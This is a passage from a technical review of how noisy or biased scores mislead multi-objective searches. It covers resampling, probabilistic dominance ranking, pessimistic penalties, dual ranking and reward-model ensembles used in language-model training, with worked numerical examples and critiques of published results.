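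They also blame the use of one target for all prompts, since some prompts allow higher scores than others. Their method builds a Pareto front for each prompt from the scores of generated images and trains the model towards it. People preferred its images nearly 80 per cent of the time. But each front consists of images selected for high scores, so errors that inflate those scores may set the target too high. Li and colleagues adapted the method for language models, and their version failed about as badly as the plain sum.

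### Evolving a set of models

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) evolves a Pareto set of models and lets users choose a trade-off afterwards, instead of training on one combined reward. It trains one expert for each objective, as a small addition to a shared language model. A gating network sets how much each expert contributes at each layer. The search evolves 20 or 40 gating networks and keeps those that add the most hypervolume.

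In each generation, the method scores parents and offspring on the same new chunk of about 1,000 prompts and discards all earlier scores. This prevents lock-in but does not correct errors in the reward models. On Beaver, a task that trades helpfulness against safety, the method reached a hypervolume of 0.807 with a Llama model, compared with 0.786 when it used NSGA-II's crowding distance to choose survivors.

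Kong and colleagues also tried to stabilise the noisy scores by keeping a network only if it was on two fronts. The first front used scores from the current chunk. The second used each older network's average score over the T chunks it had been scored on, multiplied by 1 + βT, where β is a positive constant. New networks had only their single score. On Beaver, this modified search produced a worse front than the standard search.

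Kong and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias towards old networks, which the formula makes plausible. With β = 0.1, a network that averages 0.50 over five chunks counts as 0.75, so it beats a new one that scores 0.70 on the same objective. Shrinkage would also discount the new network's single score, but it would not reward age without limit. The result is therefore evidence against this bonus and the requirement to be on both fronts, but not against averaging scores, which they did not test on its own.

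They also call the mechanism redundant, because they have a theorem that a poor network is very unlikely to survive many new chunks by luck. For scores between 0 and 1, it limits the chance of surviving T generations to ρ^T, with

ρ = 2e^(−2Dδ²)

where D is the number of prompts per chunk and δ is how far the network falls short on one objective. This limit is wrong, because a network can stay on the front through luck on the *other* objective. Suppose one network truly scores 0.30 and 0.90, and a worse one scores 0.20 and 0.8999. The tiny gap on the second objective means that noise can put the worse network on the apparent front nearly half the time. With 1,024 prompts and δ = 0.10, the theorem puts the chance below three in a billion.

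Noise may still have been a minor problem in this search, so even a sound correction might have made little visible difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error over 1,024 prompts is at most 0.016, and scoring all the networks on the same prompts makes comparisons more precise.

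## What a search gains from estimating its error

Kong and colleagues' bonus rewarded a network for its age, which is a weak indicator of how precisely the search has measured it. A search that estimates measurement error directly can remeasure options with uncertain scores, lower those scores, or rank options by the probability that one dominates another.

### Measuring the leaders again

Measuring every option n times multiplies the work by n, and most of that work goes into options the search soon discards. Repeating the measurements only for the leading options takes less work, and their scores are more likely to be inflated by lucky errors.

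Park and Ryu (2011), in *Accumulative Sampling for Noisy Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, measure each new solution twice. In each generation they measure every member of the archive (the best solutions kept so far) twice more and score it by the average of all its measurements, so a lucky first score loses its influence within a few generations. They also ran plain NSGA-II, which measured each solution four times and stored the result. In a typical run with high noise, new solutions replaced almost none of its archive, which looks like lock-in with two objectives. When NSGA-II remeasured its archive every generation and discarded the old scores, about a fifth of the archive changed each time, with the same total number of measurements.

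Keeping the old measurements in the average brought NSGA-II closer to the true front than discarding them did in 11 of 15 combinations of test problem and noise level, though on one problem, ZDT6, it was worse at every noise level.

Fieldsend and Everson, in *The Rolling Tide Evolutionary Algorithm*, add a way back for solutions that a lucky rival has pushed out. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure 100 random solutions once each. Put the nondominated ones in the archive and store the rest.
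2. Create a new solution from members of the archive and measure it once. Add it to the archive unless a member's average score dominates it.
3. Measure again the archive member with the fewest measurements, and update its average.
4. If another solution now dominates that member, move it out of the archive. If it no longer dominates some stored solution, and nothing else does, move that solution in.
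5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. For the last 5 per cent of the budget, create no new solutions and only remeasure.

A new solution with a lucky score is among the first to be measured again, because it has the fewest measurements. In the quantum control experiment, an outlier helped push real solutions out of the search permanently. With this method, those solutions could have returned once the outlier's average fell.

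The algorithm uses about half of its measurements to remeasure solutions. Keeping track of which solutions are dominated takes little computation, because each stored solution has a reference to just one solution that dominates it, and the algorithm rechecks the stored solution only when the dominating one changes.

Fieldsend and Everson compared nine algorithms on ten test problems, with 30 runs of 300,000 measurements each. For each algorithm, the table shows the percentage of the run during which its median hypervolume was the best of the nine, averaged over the problems. They calculated hypervolume from noise-free values. SPEA2 is a standard evolutionary algorithm that makes no allowance for noise.

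| Standard deviation of the noise | Rolling tide | Park and Ryu's algorithm | SPEA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 0 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 56 | 23 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 53 | 3 | 2 |

So remeasuring helped once the noise was substantial. At 0.01 it mostly wasted evaluations, since SPEA2 could use its whole budget on new solutions. The best number of repeats per new solution, from one to ten, also depended on the noise. Fewer were better at 0.01, while at 1.00 fewer were better early in the run and more were better later. Fieldsend and Everson suggest adjusting the number during the search, but their algorithm does not do this.

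The method corrects lucky scores much better than unlucky ones. A good solution with a bad first score never enters the archive, so the algorithm never measures it again. The solution can return only if those that seem to dominate it turn out to be worse than they looked.

Fieldsend and Everson also assume that averaging repeated evaluations eventually gives the true value. An error that is the same for every option would do no harm, because it leaves the dominance relations unchanged. But if the proxy is misspecified in a way that favours some options, averaging more evaluations will not remove that error.

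Fieldsend (2015), in *Elite Accumulative Sampling Strategies for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, describes repeatedly measuring the current best solutions as the most effective resampling approach so far. The evidence comes from test functions that take little compute, though, and a search that pays for a language model call on every test item could not afford anywhere near 300,000 measurements.

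### Ranking by probability of dominance

An error estimate can also replace the yes-or-no question of dominance with a probability. If the errors are normal and independent, solution A dominates solution B with probability

P(A dominates B) = Πᵢ Φ((Aᵢ − Bᵢ)/√(sᴀᵢ² + sʙᵢ²))

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the average scores on objective i, where higher is better, and sᴀᵢ and sʙᵢ are their standard errors. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below z. Park and Ryu use Student's t instead of the normal distribution, which allows for standard errors estimated from few measurements.

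In the opening example, prompt B used 500 tokens and got 11 of 16 items right, while prompt C used 600 tokens and got 12 right. C's measured accuracy is 6 points higher, but the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so the formula gives B a 35 per cent chance of being more accurate. Because B is certainly shorter, this is also its chance of dominating C. The ordinary ranking puts C on the front without showing this uncertainty.

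Park and Ryu rank each solution in a population by adding up the probabilities that each of the other solutions dominates it. A lower sum gives a better rank. The method needs no extra measurements if the size of the noise is known in advance. Otherwise the search has to repeat some measurements to estimate it.

The best-known comparison is *Fitness inheritance for noisy evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Bui, Abbass and Essam, 2005), which tested both approaches within NSGA-II on six problems. Probabilistic ranking converged better to the true front but lost diversity quickly, while repeated measurement was more robust to noise but required a lot of computation. *Effects of Noisy Multiobjective Test Functions Applied to Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* (Ryter, Hanne and Dornberger, 2020) repeats this finding in almost the same words but cites the 2005 paper for it, so it is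 not independent evidence.

Bui and colleagues proposed repeating measurements only for some solutions. As Fieldsend and Everson describe it, the search predicts a new solution's scores from those of its two parents, and repeats the measurement only if the first result falls outside the predicted range. This was competitive with full resampling and took far fewer measurements.

Park and Ryu, drawing on earlier work, attribute the more careful ranking's loss of diversity to the way NSGA-II breaks ties. NSGA-II prefers solutions in sparse regions only when their ranks are equal. Whole-number ranks are often equal, but ranks computed as sums of probabilities almost never are, so the preference rarely has any effect.

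Suppose a search must keep three of four solutions. Three of them have identical scores, so each has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of dominating each of the others, and each gets a rank of 0.50. The fourth scores slightly higher on one objective and far lower on the other. Each of the three has a 20 per cent chance of being better than the fourth on the first objective and is almost certainly better on the second, so the fourth gets a rank of 0.60. Probabilistic ranking therefore discards the fourth solution and keeps three copies of the same trade-off. Ordinary NSGA-II would treat all four as nondominated and keep the fourth because its scores are far from the others.

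Park and Ryu's remedy gives each solution two positions, one from the probabilistic ranking and one from its distance to its neighbours. It multiplies the distance position by a constant, usually above 1, and uses the lower of the two, so a solution can survive because it is far from its neighbours. They compared their full algorithm with an NSGA-II that accumulates measurements in the same way, on five problems at three noise levels. Their algorithm had the wider spread and the better hypervolume in all 15 cases, but at the highest noise level its solutions were further from the true front on four of the five problems.

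The algorithm also selects parents differently, so the ranking may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment did not include a version that ranked by probability alone, which would have directly tested the explanation for the lost diversity.

The formula has two further weaknesses. If A has a high score partly because the search selected it for that score, its lead over B is inflated, and so is its estimated probability of dominating B. Shrinking the averages before applying the formula would help. If both prompts were tested on the same items, their errors are correlated, and the formula usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

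### The case for pessimism

Sometimes no further measurement is possible, as when a hospital has to choose a treatment rule from past records. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, study this situation and derive a bound on the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. The bound holds for any kind of error, whether noise or misspecification.

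Let x* be the option with the highest true value, c the option with the highest score, and x any option at all. The regret splits into four parts:

G(x*) − G(c) = [G(x*) − G(x)] + [G(x) − M(x)] + [M(x) − M(c)] + [M(c) − G(c)]

The part M(x) − M(c) is never positive, because c has the highest score. The part M(c) − G(c) is the overestimate of the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option. Since x can be any option, it may as well be the one that gives the lowest total:

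regret ≤ minₓ {[G(x*) − G(x)] + [G(x) − M(x)]} + maxₓ [M(x) − G(x)]

The minimum is small as long as at least one good option is not badly underestimated, even if thousands of others are. But a single badly overestimated option among thousands makes the maximum large, and the guarantee is then useless.

Pessimism exploits this asymmetry. Suppose u(x) is a reliable upper limit on the size of the error for option x. Ranking options by M(x) − αu(x), with α between 0 and 1, reduces the largest possible overestimate of x from u(x) to (1 − α)u(x), but raises the largest possible underestimate from u(x) to (1 + α)u(x). The bound becomes

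regret ≤ minₓ {[G(x*) − G(x)] + (1 + α)u(x)} + (1 − α) maxₓ u(x)

Suppose one thoroughly tested option is within 0.02 of the best and has u = 0.03, while the least tested option has u = 0.30. Without pessimism, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.35. With α = 1, it is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.08. If u is the same for every option, pessimism doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

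Full pessimism (α = 1) always has the best guarantee under Buckman and colleagues' bound, because no u(x) exceeds the largest one and so raising α can never raise the bound. The bound therefore does not show what they write, that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. Raising α can still worsen the actual result. Suppose one option's true value and score are both 0.75, with u = 0.25, and another's are both 0.60, with u = 0.05. Ranking by score picks the first option, which is better. With α = 1, the penalised scores are 0.50 and 0.55, so the search picks the second option and loses 0.15 in true value because it has underestimated the first.

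Buckman and colleagues found both outcomes in experiments with small video games. The methods learned from 500,000 moves recorded by players ranging from nearly optimal to random. Methods without pessimism, which took the data at face value, did well when the recorded play was varied and badly when it came from a near-optimal player, who leaves most alternatives untried. Pessimistic learning did well with near-optimal data and improved somewhat on the recorded play when the data were more varied. In the game Freeway, however, pessimistic learning barely improved on copying the recorded player, while the method without pessimism came close to optimal play on moderately varied data.

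At the time, Buckman and colleagues saw no way to compute a useful u(x) for neural networks. The practical alternative was to penalise any departure from the recorded behaviour, which in effect treats all unfamiliar actions as equally uncertain. This penalty remains even when the data leave no real doubt, so the method may never find the best policy, however much data it has. The KL penalty in language-model training has a similar limitation, because it depends on the distance from the starting model rather than on where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

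### Two rankings at once

A penalty needs a value for α, and setting it too high discards good but uncertain options. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization*, fit a surrogate model to a fixed dataset. They avoid relying on the penalised score alone by giving each candidate two values per objective: the surrogate's prediction and a pessimistic version of it. NSGA-II then treats these values as separate objectives when it sorts the candidates, so a problem with two objectives becomes one with four.

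For example, candidate X has predicted scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and pessimistic scores of 0.60 and 0.50. Candidate Y has predicted scores of 0.75 and 0.65 and pessimistic scores of 0.70 and 0.60. X dominates Y on the predicted scores alone. Neither dominates the other when the pessimistic scores are also compared, so both can stay in the search.

The method sets the size of the penalty using data the surrogate was not fitted to. For a Gaussian process, it raises the penalty until the pessimistic value is no better than the true one for, say, 90 per cent of those data points. Sorting takes about twice as long in the worst case, which is negligible compared with the time an expensive test takes.

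Dual ranking can withdraw a false judgement that solution A dominates solution B, but it cannot reverse it. If A has better predictions on both objectives, B can never dominate A, because the predictions are among the four values compared. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless illustrate the method with a case where the surrogate wrongly puts A above B and the correction puts B above A. The method also withdraws some true judgements, which weakens selection.

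The tests covered four kinds of surrogate on 11 benchmark problems, with and without dual ranking. These are the combined counts for the default 90 per cent setting.

| Measure | Better with dual ranking | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions for the final solutions | 28 | 1 | 15 |
| Distance from the true front | 21 | 4 | 19 |
| True hypervolume | 18 | 16 | 10 |

Dual ranking therefore found solutions whose predicted values were more trustworthy, but those solutions were closer to the true front only about half the time. Similarly, the evidence that Cattelani and Fortino's learned correction improved estimates in biomarker searches was stronger than the evidence that it improved solutions.

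One version of the method also had the best average rank against five published competitors, 3.25 compared with 3.38 for the runner-up. The lead is very small and the competitors use different search algorithms, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dual ranking itself.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model normally gives one number per reply. To estimate its error, developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how far their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of error-estimation methods from ETH Zurich, calls ensembles the predominant approach. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both used the simplest version, in which the members differ only in their random seeds. Other researchers also give each member a different resample of the training comparisons. To save computation, many later ensembles use one shared pretrained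 language model, with only a small separately trained part for each member.

The usual penalised reward is the average score minus β times the standard deviation across members. This is the same pessimism as before, with disagreement as u(x). Here are three invented replies, scored by five models, with β = 1.

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
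| X | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 2.0 |
| Y | 3.5, 1.0, 2.8, 0.9, 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Z | 2.7, 2.6, 2.5, 2.8, 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 2.44 | 1.0 |

Y has a higher average than X, but the models disagree about Y, so the penalised score correctly favours X. Z is the worst of the three, yet it scores highest with or without the penalty. All five models overrate Z by about the same amount, and no value of β would put X ahead of it.

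The score from model k is G + b + eₖ, where G is the true value, b is the error all members share, and eₖ is the member's own error. The average score is G + b + ē, where ē is the average of the members' own errors. One member therefore differs from the average by eₖ − ē. The shared error b cancels, so no measure of disagreement between members depends on it. Adding members makes ē smaller but does not change b.

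Which errors the members share depends on how developers build the ensemble. Using different seeds reveals error from the randomness of training. Resampling the comparisons also reveals some of the error due to which comparisons happened to be in the dataset. But if the annotators preferred long, confident replies, every resample contains that preference and every member learns it. Members built on the same pretrained model also miss any distinctions that model misses. An ensemble can therefore measure some of the error that a search with a single reward model has to treat as misspecification, but only the part that varies between members.

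The guarantee for pessimism also fails here. It requires u(x) to be at least as large as the error for every option, but for Z the disagreement is 0.16 and the error is 1.6. Optimisation favours such replies because they have high scores and almost no penalty. Finding the error requires a measurement that does not share it, such as new judgements of the selected replies by people without the original annotators' bias.

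### Better uncertainty and better policies

*RewardUQ* examines how good uncertainty estimates are. According to the paper, most earlier studies chose one way of estimating uncertainty and looked at its effect on later training, without checking the estimates themselves. Each reward model gives a reply a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu. If two replies score 1.0 and 0, each plus or minus 0.6, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 73 per cent probability that an annotator prefers the first, with a range from 45 to 90 per cent. The prediction does not count as confident because the intervals overlap.

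The study's main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = T/(W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F/((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of comparisons the model gets right, T the share it gets right with confidence, and F the share it gets wrong with confidence. A model with W = 0.70, T = 0.35 and F = 0.03 scores 0.39. A more accurate model with W = 0.75, T = 0.30 and F = 0.075 scores 0.19, because it is too often confident when it is wrong.

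The study also measures calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among comparisons where it gives a 70 per cent probability that the annotator will prefer a particular reply, the annotator prefers that reply about 70 per cent of the time. For the intervals, the test is whether the observed frequency falls outside the predicted limits.

Model size and initialisation affected the results most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it would have done better with models already tuned for scoring replies. A developer may therefore gain more from a better starting model than from a more elaborate uncertainty estimator.

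An uncertainty penalty can change what the policy learns only if uncertainty differs between replies, so better calibration does not by itself produce a better policy. If the intervals are equally wide for every reply, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, even when the intervals are perfectly calibrated. If a reward model's intervals are all twice as wide as they should be, the model is poorly calibrated, but halving the penalty's weight gives exactly the same penalised rewards as correct intervals would.

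Calibration tests also miss the same errors as ensembles when the test data are of the same kind as the training data. If annotators overrate long replies in both the training and held-out comparisons, a model that shares their bias can look accurate and well calibrated. Good calibration on ordinary replies, like good accuracy, may not carry over to the unusual replies that optimisation selects. Testing whether uncertainty estimates help would require training policies with and without them, using the same resources, and judging the policies' replies with a measure that neither the reward models nor their annotators influenced.
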